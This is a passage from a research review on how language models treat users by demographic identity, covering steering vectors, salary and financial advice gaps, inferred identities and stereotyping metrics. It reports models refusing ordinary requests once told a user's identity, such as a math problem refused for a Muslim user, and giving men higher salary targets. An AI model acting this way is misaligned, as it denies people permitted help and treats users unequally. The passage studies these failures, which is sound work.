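| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The full method did best for every model, but the simple vectors did worse than a persona prompt for three of the four models. Part of the improvement came from the noise, which makes answers more varied but contains no information about any group. The demographic vectors also helped, since removing them from the full method raised the divergence for every model, to 0.97 for Qwen2.5 7B.

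Because the main results are broken down by topic rather than by demographic group, they show that the simulated population as a whole became more realistic, but not that the simulated Catholics became more like real Catholics.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, checked each group. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the profiles of 5,141 Americans who had voted for Biden or Trump in 2020 and had it predict each person's vote. They then built a vector from the profiles of 100 White voters and 100 Black, Hispanic or Asian voters, and added it to the model's internal activations while it made its predictions.

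The vector changed 367 votes, 315 of them from Trump to Biden. This table shows how far the predicted Democratic share was from the real one:

| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 1.4 points | 6.6 points |
| Worst racial group | 16.9 points | 18.2 points |
| Worse of the two genders | 5.2 points | 10.1 points |
| Worst education group | 6.0 points | 9.8 points |

The vector didn't reduce the racial error it was meant to address, and it roughly doubled the gender error. Accuracy on individual votes fell by only 0.6 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the increase in gender error. With a vector four times as strong, the model predicted a Democratic vote for 99% of 200 sampled voters.

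One likely reason is that the profiles also listed ideology, education and other attributes. If the White voters in the sample were more conservative than the others, the vector would have captured ideology as well as race. The test was also crude. It used a single vector for three racial groups, and that vector moved predictions for White voters toward the Democrats too. A separate vector for each group might work better.

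Changing the voter's profile helped more with gender. When Qi and colleagues deleted the voter's gender, Llama's worst gender error fell from 4.9 to 3.8 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 10.7 to 6.2. Deleting race, however, raised the average error across racial groups by about 40% for both models, so removing demographic information does not always reduce error.

### Why one vector may not be enough

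A single vector may be too simple to represent a perspective. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that measuring political opinions on a single axis can mix up different concepts. Kozlowski and colleagues provide more direct evidence by examining what happens inside a model when it is prompted to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

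They placed 9,493 common words on 33 scales, including liberal–conservative, good–bad and soft–hard. In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative scale had almost no correlation with its position on the good–bad scale (0.02). With the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" tended to be closer to "good" (0.75), and with the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" did (0.79). Other relations also changed. For example, "hard" moved closer to "good" and "strong" with the conservative persona.

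Adding a constant vector can't directly produce such changes. Each scale is the difference between the activations for opposite words, such as "soft" and "hard". Adding the same vector to both activations leaves their difference unchanged, so the scales keep the same relations to each other at that layer. Later layers may still respond in more complicated ways.

The changes also resemble differences between real political texts. The researchers trained simple word-association models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. Across eight language models, the differences between the two personas correlated with the differences between the liberal and conservative texts at 0.64 on average.

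This is some of the best evidence that a persona prompt can change more than a model's style. It is still not evidence that the model reasons like ordinary liberals or conservatives, because campaign emails and partisan podcasts may exaggerate what their audiences think. The largest change, that each persona associates its own side with being good, was also the most predictable. Party is probably an easy case, since so much text is openly partisan. A similar test for Baptists or people over 65 would need a large amount of text by ordinary members of those groups.

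## Measuring the cost in accuracy, safety and quality of advice

An assistant that knows its user is a 71-year-old Baptist should still add up her medical bills correctly. To test this, researchers can ask a model the same question several times, changing only whether the user is described as a 71-year-old Baptist, a 30-year-old atheist, or not at all. If the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking, a consistent difference in the results is a problem caused by personalization. Researchers can compare each identity with the version that has none to see whether personalization makes the model worse overall, and compare the identities with each other to see whether some users get worse results than others.

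### Telling a real loss from noise

Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 questions right (80%) without an identity and 390 right (78%) with one. If the researchers had used a different set of 500 questions each time, the margin of error on this two-point gap would be 5 points.

Using the same questions both times is more precise, because only the questions where the result changed matter. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, 20 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in ten, so the gap may be noise. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions (80 and 40), it would happen less than one time in a thousand.

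Models give different answers even to identical prompts, so researchers should run the prompts without an identity twice and count how many answers change between the two runs. If adding an identity changes about 30 answers, and about 30 also change between these two runs, the identity isn't what makes the answers unstable.

One pair of replies is weak evidence of bias. Evil HR Lady's *AI Tools Are Advising Women and Minorities to Ask for Lower Pay* (2025) repeats a widely shared example in which OpenAI's o3 told a female job applicant to ask for $280,000 and a male applicant to ask for $400,000. A model with no gender bias could produce such a pair if its salary advice varied enough from run to run.

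Testing many identities also produces false positives. If 31 identities make no difference and researchers run independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is an 80% chance that at least one identity will appear to matter. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so a result here would need a p-value below 0.0016.

### Stated identities in older models

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) prompted four models to adopt each of 19 personas, such as "a physically disabled person" or "a lifelong Republican", and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects including math, law, medicine and programming. For each persona and question set, the researchers averaged nine runs, three with each of three wordings of the persona prompt.

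GPT-3.5 scored a third lower on average when told to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. In 58% of its errors as the disabled person, it declined to answer. As a religious person, it scored 69% lower on college chemistry than as "a human". As a man, a woman or a Caucasian person, its overall score did not drop significantly. Yet when asked directly whether disabled people are worse at math, it answered that disability has nothing to do with math ability.

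For GPT-3.5, 80% of the personas had a significantly lower score on at least one dataset, compared with 42% for GPT-4 Turbo. One significant result in 24 can occur by chance, but chance can't explain losing a third of the score across all the datasets. The prompts may have contributed to the lower scores. One included an instruction that responses should mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which could lead the model to guess how able such a person is.

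An assistant's task is different because the identity belongs to its user. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) tested models with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant. I am", followed by one of 31 identities. They chose this wording because, with it, models usually remembered the user's identity and never mistook it for their own. They measured accuracy in general knowledge, math and programming, and safety as the share of harmful requests that the model didn't fulfill.

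In one example, a model refused a simple math problem about the profit from renovating and selling a house after learning that the user was Muslim. It objected that the question promoted illegal activities.

Vijjini and colleagues summarize the differences between identities in a personalization bias score,

PB = √( average of ‖f(u) − μ‖² ),

where f(u) is the model's performance for identity u and μ is its average performance across identities. If three identities score 78, 80 and 82 on accuracy, PB is 1.6. The researchers combined accuracy and safety, and found scores between 1.63 and 4.76 for the open models.

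This score doesn't measure losses that affect all users equally. Mixtral became much less accurate when given any identity, but its PB would have been 0 if every identity had lowered its accuracy by the same amount. The direction of the effect also depended on the model, since adding an identity lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on general knowledge but raised GPT-4o's.

Safety varied too. Models typically refused more harmful requests when the user was a minor and tended to refuse fewer when the user was non-binary. But a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so a good test also needs harmless requests, such as the one about the house.

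The fixes only partly reduced PB. Telling Llama 3.1 8B that its reasoning and safety should not depend on the user's identity reduced PB from 3.53 to 1.84, but such instructions often lowered accuracy. Training a version of Mistral 7B with direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced PB from 3.60 to 3.27, and adding identities to the training prompts reduced it further to 3.17.

### Has the loss shrunk?

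The largest losses have probably shrunk with newer models. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o already did better than GPT-3.5 in these two studies. The 2025 study behind the o3 salary example found mostly similar scores for men and women on knowledge quizzes, according to a secondhand account on the marketing blog Mr Branding (2025). The newer research described below uses different tests from the older studies, so it can't show how much the losses have shrunk.

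Newer models do still give less reliable answers when the context changes. Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For questions about health and for harmful requests, they added a simulated conversation that hinted at the user's first language, education, insurance status or style of speaking. They then asked the original question and calculated two rates:

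- The degradation rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. In the earlier example it is 20 out of 400, or 5%.
- The flip rate is the share of all questions where the result changes in either direction. In the example it is 30 out of 500, or 6%.

Performance fell considerably on three of the four benchmarks. However, the researchers also tested misleading hints, such as a wrong answer inserted into the question, so the overall drop doesn't isolate the effect of identity. Both rates are also above zero for any model whose answers vary from run to run.

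Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, using 100 personas. Consistency between personas ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, and Grok-4 was the most consistent. This is a weak test of accuracy, because a model can give different people different facts that are all correct.

Personalization can also make an answer worse even when all its facts are right. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives the example of a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's interest in cosmetic surgery. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) investigated the cause of such irrelevant personalization by testing models with a user profile, with memories retrieved from earlier conversations, with both, and with neither. The profile lowered the judge's score by 2.05 points, while the memories alone made almost no difference.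 For sycophancy, the profile lowered the score by 2.08 points and the memories by 0.56.

Memories can affect safety, though. In Vijjini and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 refused more harmful requests when told the user's identity. But *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that assistants with harmless memories of the user were easier to misuse in most categories of harm.

### Identities that the model infers

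Most people don't state their demographics before asking a question, but a model may infer them. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating an age, gender, race or social class, and then asked for six pieces of advice. The topics were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people and beer with men.

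When users who hadn't stated their race or gender asked the models to identify it, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of conversations, which revealed almost nothing about what they had guessed. The researchers therefore trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the user's group from the model's internal activations. They trained the probes only on introductions, including some with no demographic information, then applied them later in the conversation.

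After conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time for Gemma, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. A second method compared how likely the model was to complete a sentence about the user with each group's name, and it also showed an effect of stereotypes.

A probe might be detecting the topic of Asian food rather than the model's guess about the user, so the models' answers to indirect questions are important evidence. When a user asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop, although the user had never mentioned being Korean or Asian.

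Stating an identity didn't always prevent this. When users stated one gender but talked about interests associated with another, the probe found the wrong gender in Llama in up to 38.6% of conversations.

The researchers tried to correct the model's guesses by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations, much like the steering vectors described earlier. This worked well when the user had stated an identity, making the stated group the model's most likely completion in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. Steering too strongly made the model answer with only the group's name.

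When users had not stated an identity, the researchers steered the model toward "no information", and its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The method therefore works worst for users who have said nothing about themselves, for whom a neutral assumption matters most.

This study measured what models assume about users, not whether their advice gets worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) examined the consequences by having Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B complete sentences from Wikipedia on sensitive topics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English, they almost never refused, but their responses were less sanitized. A test using only stated identities would have missed the second effect. Haq and Saldías used only one instruction per dialect, so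 the result may depend on its exact wording.

### Replies to language associated with women

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied a subtler cue, the style in which a request is worded. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other version was more direct. Human raters checked 60 of the rewritten requests and judged that 57 still asked for the same thing as the original.

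They measured complexity in several ways, including the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which uses the same measure to study whether models write more complex text for experts, gives the formula as

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Text averaging 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word is at a grade 8 reading level. With averages of 20 words and 1.7 syllables, it is at grade 12.

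The version associated with women generally produced simpler, less formal replies. The effect was clearest for emails and weakest for resignation letters, of which there were only 27. All four models, including GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, were old.

One explanation is that the models were mirroring the user's style. To test this, Van Koevering and Field calculated how well each feature of a prompt could explain variation in the same feature of GPT-4's reply. The highest figure was 34% of the variation, for the number of unique words in job applications. Most were far lower, including 3.7% for formality in emails.

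That makes simple mirroring unlikely, but another explanation remains. In the paper's example, the direct version is "Compose an email" and the other is "Let's compose an email together". The reply to the second begins with a friendly offer of help and a remark about starting with a basic structure. Such remarks would make the whole reply simpler and less formal even if the email itself were just as good. Researchers could check this by scoring only the text the user would send.

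The effect also doesn't show that the models were guessing the user's gender, since telling the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name made almost no difference. A man who hedges would presumably get the simpler reply too, but if women hedge more, they would get it more often. Hedges appeared in only about 5% of the real prompts the researchers checked, and tag questions in fewer than 1%, so the difference in replies to real men and women is probably smaller than in the experiment.

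Simpler writing is not always worse, and many work emails would benefit from it. Dunham (2026) reports in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* that the researchers also had an AI compare the replies, and it usually judged those to the direct prompts more authoritative and competent. Judgments from colleagues and employers would be more useful.

### Advice about salaries

The clearest recent evidence of unequal advice comes from Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. They ran 86,000 queries about job negotiations for candidates who had the same qualifications and jobs and differed only in signs of gender.

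In the first 6,000 queries, the candidate stated a gender, age and occupation and asked for open-ended advice. Men got salary targets $2,408 higher on average, with a margin of error of about $300. The researchers registered their predictions in advance for the other 80,000 queries, which signaled gender only through names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher targets for men. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had by far the largest, at $15,915. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were in between.

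The gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, so the smaller ones would be hard to notice in individual replies. With 20,000 queries per model, even the smallest gap is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller tests could miss gaps of this size, which may help explain why Weeber and colleagues rarely found an effect of names in theirs.

The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate. They tended to put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and help with relocation higher for men, although none of the prompts mentioned children or family plans. After the Bonferroni correction, the rankings of every item except wellness programs still differed by gender. When 500 American adults rated how strongly they associated each item with being a caregiver or a breadwinner, their ratings had a correlation of −0.71 with the models' gender differences,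 meaning that items associated with caregivers tended to rank lower for men than for women.

Users can't easily notice this kind of bias. Advice to ask for parental leave is reasonable, and a woman who gets it can't see what the model would have told a man. The study doesn't show whether people follow the advice or end up earning less because of it. Its larger experiment also used only stereotypically White names.

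Employers could get biased estimates too. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), models given matched résumés estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. Asking the models to focus on the name usually widened the gap.

### Financial advice in India

For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) collected 31,734 GPT-4o responses to the same request for financial advice from invented Indian personas. The prompts didn't specify how much money a persona had. GPT-4o estimated each persona's wealth, income and savings, gave advice, and then estimated what those figures would be if the persona followed the advice.

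When the personas varied by gender but not by district or caste, GPT-4o gave the men on average 60.1% more total resources than the women before the advice and 46.8% more after it. These averages overstate the typical difference because some personas, especially older ones, were very rich. The median man had 8% more than the median woman before the advice and 20% more after it.

According to an AI judge, men more often got advice about investing and entrepreneurship, and women about cautious saving and basic financial literacy. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of a sample of the judge's assessments. But a keyword count showed little difference in topics, so the bias seems to lie more in how the model framed the advice.

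Adding the persona's district reduced the gap to 2.5% before the advice and 7.9% after it. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it has less information about where someone lives. That is plausible, but according to the paper's tables, the personas with a district were all young, while the others were up to 70 years old. Average resources before the advice were also about one-ninth as large in the district prompts. Because the gender gap was largest among the oldest personas, some or all of the reduction could come from age. Testing this would require adding the district to otherwise identical prompts.

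The caste results show that leaving out an identity doesn't produce a neutral baseline. GPT-4o treated personas with no stated caste much like those in the relatively privileged "General" category. After the advice, personas from Scheduled Castes had ₹114,000 less on average than those in the General category.

Other research suggests that the gender gap in actual recommendations is smaller. According to SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026), Foltyn and Olsson found that 33 models recommended, on average, a stock allocation 1.8 percentage points higher for one gender than for the other. The same article describes a study in which economists had GPT-5.2 answer questions written by 1,000 Americans, then simulated the effects of following its advice. In the simulation, most people made sounder financial decisions than they do now. Unequal advice can therefore still be better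 than none, so researchers should report both how advice differs between groups and how it compares with no advice.

### Justified and unjustified differences

The matched-identity test assumes that the right answer is the same for everyone, which is sometimes false. If the woman in Alabama asks whether she can take ibuprofen every day, a good assistant should consider her age, because older people have a higher risk of stomach bleeding, but ignore that she is a Baptist. Age also justifies refusing to write sexual content for a minor.

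A three-step test can separate such cases from bias:

1. Before running the experiment, write down which fact could justify a different answer and why it matters to the user's request.
2. Give the model that fact, and make it the same for both identities. If the difference disappears, the model was using the identity to guess the fact. If it remains, the identity itself is changing the answer.
3. If the identity is the relevant fact, as age is for the risk of bleeding, compare each answer with the right answer for that user. The difference between the answers should be no larger than the evidence supports.

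| Difference in the advice | What could justify it | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lower salary target for a woman | Less experience or a less senior job | Unjustified, because the gap remained when these were the same |
| More emphasis on parental leave for a woman | Plans to have children | Not tested, because neither candidate mentioned such plans |
| More cautious investments for a woman | Less money or a shorter time to invest | Unclear, because the model guessed how much money each persona had |
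| Stronger warning about daily ibuprofen for a 71-year-old | Age itself | Justified if the warning fits the medical evidence |

The salary case is the clearest. The user asked what to aim for, and other women's lower pay is not a reason for her to ask for less. A lower number might still be an accurate prediction of what a woman will be paid, since women earn less than men on average. Pay law makes a similar distinction. *Before a Human Reads the Name* notes that EU rules require employers to assess a gender pay gap of 5% or more if they can't justify it by "objective, gender-neutral criteria". The rule applies to employers, not AI models, but its criteria would work well in the first step of the test.

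Parental leave is a harder case because, if women on average value it more than men do, mentioning it first to women might help more of them than it harms. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group's average to someone who has said nothing about her own preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They also cite research suggesting that the gender difference in preferences for family-friendly jobs shrinks when people see how much those jobs cost them in long-term pay.

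The harm from a wrong guess matters too. A healthy 71-year-old who gets an unnecessary warning about ibuprofen loses a few seconds, while a woman who asks for $15,000 less than she could have may lose that much every year. Treating everyone identically would improve the salary advice. But a model that gave everyone the same answer about ibuprofen would score perfectly for consistency while either leaving out a warning that older users need or giving it to people who don't need it.

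## Measuring stereotyping

An assistant can be equally accurate and polite with everyone and still treat the woman in Alabama as if she were the average Baptist. To detect this, researchers have a model simulate many real people and compare its answers with the ones those people gave.

Take a made-up survey in which five older and five younger people rate the importance of religion in their lives from 1 to 10. A model predicts each person's rating from a profile. The people are in the same order in both columns:

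| | Real answers | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 |
| Younger people | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |

The real averages are 6 and 4, while the model's are 7 and 3.

### Variety within groups

The variance ratio compares how much answers differ within a group:

standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of the real answers.

The ratio of simulated to real variation is 1 if the simulated people's answers vary as much as real people's and 0 if the simulated people all give the same answer. For the older people, it is 0.63 / 2 = 0.32, so the model keeps about a third of the real variation.

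Recent models' predictions still vary much less than people's real answers. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six models the profiles of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents and had them predict each person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. Within income groups, the standard deviation of the real answers averaged 2.17. The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash's predictions was 76% of that, and the figures for the other five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, were 40–47%.

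The simulations did show life satisfaction varying most among the poorest people, as it does in reality. Ordinary regression models, which Powdthavee fitted for comparison, also produced too little variety in roughly the right pattern, so the loss isn't unique to language models. The prompt may have added to the loss by asking for the answer each person would "most likely" give, since most likely answers vary less than real ones.

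Another way to measure variety is to count identical answers. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real respondents with the same attributes. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) counted the subgroups in which more than 95% of members gave the same answer to a question about abortion. This was true of 40% of real American subgroups and 80% of the subgroups that GPT-4 and Llama 405B simulated.

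The loss also depends on the question. Simulated samples in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) kept on average about 24% of the spread in real World Values Survey answers, but up to 70% on homosexuality in Singapore, where the issue is contested.

### Distance between groups

Bias amplification compares the gaps between groups:

distance between the model's group centers / distance between the real group centers.

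In the example, the ratio is 4 / 2 = 2, so the model doubles the real difference. With several questions, the distance is the sum of the gaps on each. The ratio ignores direction, so a model that swapped the two groups' averages would get a perfect 1. Distinctive profile correlation, described earlier, captures the direction of differences but not their size.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, use a similar ratio for countries. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each country's answers are from the average of all countries, then divide the model's mean divergence by the human mean. When the prompt named only the country, four open models scored between 184% and 501%, so they exaggerated national differences. When each persona also had a detailed biography, the scores fell to between 14% and 59%, so the countries' answers were too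 similar. Chae and colleagues drew the biographies' attributes from the same list for every country, which probably explains part of this similarity.

These percentages overstate how much the gaps between groups change, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. If two countries split 60/40 and 40/60 on a question and the model makes it 70/30 and 30/70, the gap doubles but the score is about 415%. Similarly, a score of 501% corresponds to gaps a little over twice their real size, and 14% to gaps a little over a third of their real size.

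The detailed biographies usually came closest to each country's real answers on conventional measures, so a developer who relied on those measures would have chosen the method that erased the most difference between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found across 150 everyday scenarios that models can also understate differences without such biographies.

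Several studies detect stereotyping by measuring the share of variation that group membership explains, but this share rises both when a model exaggerates the gap between groups and when it reduces the variety within them. Among the ten real people, the variance between age groups is 1 and the variance within them is 4, so age explains 1 / 5 = 20% of the variation. In the model's answers, these variances are 4 and 0.4, so age explains 4 / 4.4 = 91%. Even if the model had kept the gap at its real size, the lost variety alone would have raised the share to 1 / 1.4 = 71%.

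In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explain 60–69% of simulated attitudes to gender roles, which could mean that the simulation exaggerates differences between groups, loses variety within them, or both. The paper also measured the gaps between groups directly, to see how the distortion would affect decisions such as which group a marketing team should target. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between the most and least favorable groups was 2.3 times its real size on US questions and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Education groups differed by 74 points in the simulation, but by less than 5 in reality, on whether people or the government should be responsible for providing for everyone.

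The model also misidentified which group held a view most strongly in 50% of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

### The share of users pulled toward the center

The homogenization rate looks at individuals. For each user, let h be the person's real answers, m the model's answers for that person, and c the center of the person's group, meaning the median real answer to each question. The rate is the share of users for whom

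distance(m, c) < distance(h, c),

where the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences over all questions.

The older people's center is 6. The model predicted 6 for the person who answered 3 and 8 for the person who answered 9, so both count as pulled toward the center. The other three do not, so the rate is 40%. This is low for a model that lost two-thirds of the variety and doubled the gap between the groups. The rate leaves out some of the exaggeration because the model's predictions overshot the real center.

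Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, introduced the measure to find out whether demographic profiles help models represent individuals or only groups. They took 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and 55 questions, five from each of 11 areas such as religion and trust. Seven models answered the questions in three conditions:

- without any information about the user
- with a profile listing attributes such as age, education, occupation, social class, continent and immigration status
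- after a conversation of up to five turns in which the user asked for advice about a career or investments

They scored accuracy as the correlation between a user's 55 answers and the model's, averaged over all users. The two figures for conversations are for career and investment advice:

| Model | Correlation, no information | Correlation, profile | Correlation, conversation | Pulled to center, profile | Pulled to center, conversation |
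|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
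| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Adding a profile raised the correlation for five of the seven models. For GPT-5.1 it rose from 0.584 to 0.613, but the model placed 80.8% of users closer to their group's center than their own answers did. Zhong and colleagues compare this with a human baseline of about 50% and conclude that profiles improve accuracy by replacing individuals with group prototypes. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model placed a higher share of users closer to the center.

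The other measures show that this happened in different ways. GPT-5.1 had a variance ratio of 0.55 and a bias amplification of 0.95, so it lost variety within groups without exaggerating the differences between them. QwQ, a reasoning model, kept as much variety as real people (1.04) but exaggerated group differences the most (1.77).

### The permutation test

A model could pull everyone toward the middle of the whole population without using demographics at all. To rule this out, Zhong and colleagues used a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels so that each user landed in a random group, recalculated the homogenization rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They then calculated

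z = (real rate − average shuffled rate) / standard deviation of the shuffled rates.

Suppose the real rate for age groups is 80%, and the shuffled rates average 78% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Then z is 4. A gap that large would almost never happen by chance, so the model's answers are very likely related to age.

GPT-5.1 had an average z of 5.4. Its results were significant for all six attributes, as were those of four other models. Llama 3.1 8B's results were significant for only one attribute and Qwen2.5 7B's for three.

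The test shows that demographics matter, but not how much. In the made-up case, the rate is 30 points above the human baseline, but 28 of those points also appear with random groups, and only 2 depend on the user's real age group. Zhong and colleagues report the z-scores but not the average shuffled rates, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5.1's 80.8% reflects a pull toward demographic groups rather than toward people in general.

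### Stereotyping or sensible guessing

The human baseline comes from comparing each person with another real member of the same group and checking which is closer to the group's center. By symmetry, each is closer about half the time, however much the group's members agree. A model that answers by picking a random member of the group would therefore match the 50% baseline.

That is what a stand-in for survey respondents should do, but it is a poor way to predict an individual. If a model knows only that someone is one of the five older people, always answering 6 gives an average squared error of 4, while answering as a random one of the five gives an error of 8. Always answering 6 moves four of the five people toward the center and leaves the fifth, who is already there, unchanged, so the homogenization rate is 80%. With 55 questions, almost nobody is exactly at the center, so the best guess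 from the group alone would have a homogenization rate close to 100%.

Even a model that predicts individuals accurately would have a high homogenization rate. Suppose it predicts 3.3, 5.1, 6, 6.9 and 8.7 for the older people. These predictions are nearly perfect and keep 90% of the variety, but the rate is again 80% because it counts how many predictions shift toward the center, not how far they shift.

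Some of this movement is unavoidable in good predictions. If a model's information explains 25% of the variation in people's answers, the predictions with the smallest squared error have only half the real spread. Powdthavee's regression models lost variety for this reason. A high homogenization rate is therefore not enough to show stereotyping, because sensible guesses based on little information can also produce one.

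Zhong and colleagues reply that Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 0.599 to 0.550 when it was given a profile, yet it still pulled 69.4% of users toward the center. They argue that this rules out accuracy as the reason for the pull. The result does show that a model can pull users toward the center without predicting their answers better. But a model can use a profile to predict what a group thinks and still predict badly, and one model's failure doesn't explain why the five that improved also pulled users toward the center. Qwen2.5 7B is also one of the two models for which the permutation test gave little evidence that the pull was demographic.

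A more direct test would subtract the group's center from both the user's answers and the model's, then correlate what is left. The result would be around 0 if the model's answers reflected only the group, and higher if they also reflected how the person differs from it. For the five older people it is 0.95, so that model ranks them almost correctly but makes them too similar. It would also help to correlate the group's median answers with each user's. If that correlation is higher than GPT-5.1's 0.613, the model has added nothing beyond the group's median answers.

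### Conversations instead of profiles

Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered the homogenization rate for all seven models, and GPT-5.1's fell to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short label triggers a group prototype, while the details in a conversation override it.

But GPT-5.1's answers also matched the users less well. The correlation was 0.539 after conversations about careers and 0.574 after conversations about investments, compared with 0.584 with no information about the user. Three other models also did worse with conversations than without them. Of the seven models, those that stayed closest to the group centers after a conversation tended to match the users best.

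An answer can be far from the center because it is right about an unusual person or because it is wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest homogenization rate when given a profile, at 28%, and also the lowest accuracy. In one example, it wrote that it would rate a 57-year-old Serbian clerk's confidence in elections as "None at all", then chose the option for "a great deal".

The conversations also contained little true information about the person beyond the profile. GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the same demographic attributes, so details such as the clerk's interest in an Excel certificate were probably invented. They can move a model away from the group's center, but there is no reason to expect them to move it toward the real clerk.

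The other measures don't clearly show that individuality returned either. After conversations, the variance ratio fell for every model except GPT-5.1, so people in the same group became more alike. The average pull toward the center grew stronger for five of the seven models, which is hard to reconcile with a lower share of users being pulled. Bias amplification improved most clearly, with five models above 1 with a profile and only two after a conversation.

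Zhong and colleagues repeated the test with 80 real conversations from PRISM, a dataset of people talking to chatbots. For three of four models, answers were significantly further from the group centers than when the models were given a profile. Using real conversations addresses the worry about invented users, but the test measured only distance from the center, not whether the answers were right.

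They also shortened the career conversations for 200 users. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was 85.1% after one turn, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after all five. DeepSeek-V3's fell more gradually, from 61.6% to 36.6%, and Qwen2.5 72B's barely changed. Most of the demographic words came in the first turn, so the later drop is probably due more to the other things users said. It is still unknown whether the longer conversations made the answers more accurate.

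### Adding memories of the user's values

In a small experiment with GPT-5.1, Zhong and colleagues kept the profile and added a few of the user's own survey answers, rewritten in the style of an assistant's memory (for example, that the user strongly values family). The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%.

They suggest that the statements worked as further clues to the user's group, noting that people's values are related to their demographics. Better individual predictions could also produce this result, because even an excellent prediction usually lies slightly closer to the center than the user's actual answer. The correlation between the predictions and the users' answers would help separate the two explanations, but they don't report it for this experiment. They describe the result as preliminary.

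### Flattened groups in open-ended answers

Multiple-choice answers can't show whether a simulated person sounds like a member of the group it represents. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared open-ended answers from 3,200 people with those of four models from 2023, including GPT-4, across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

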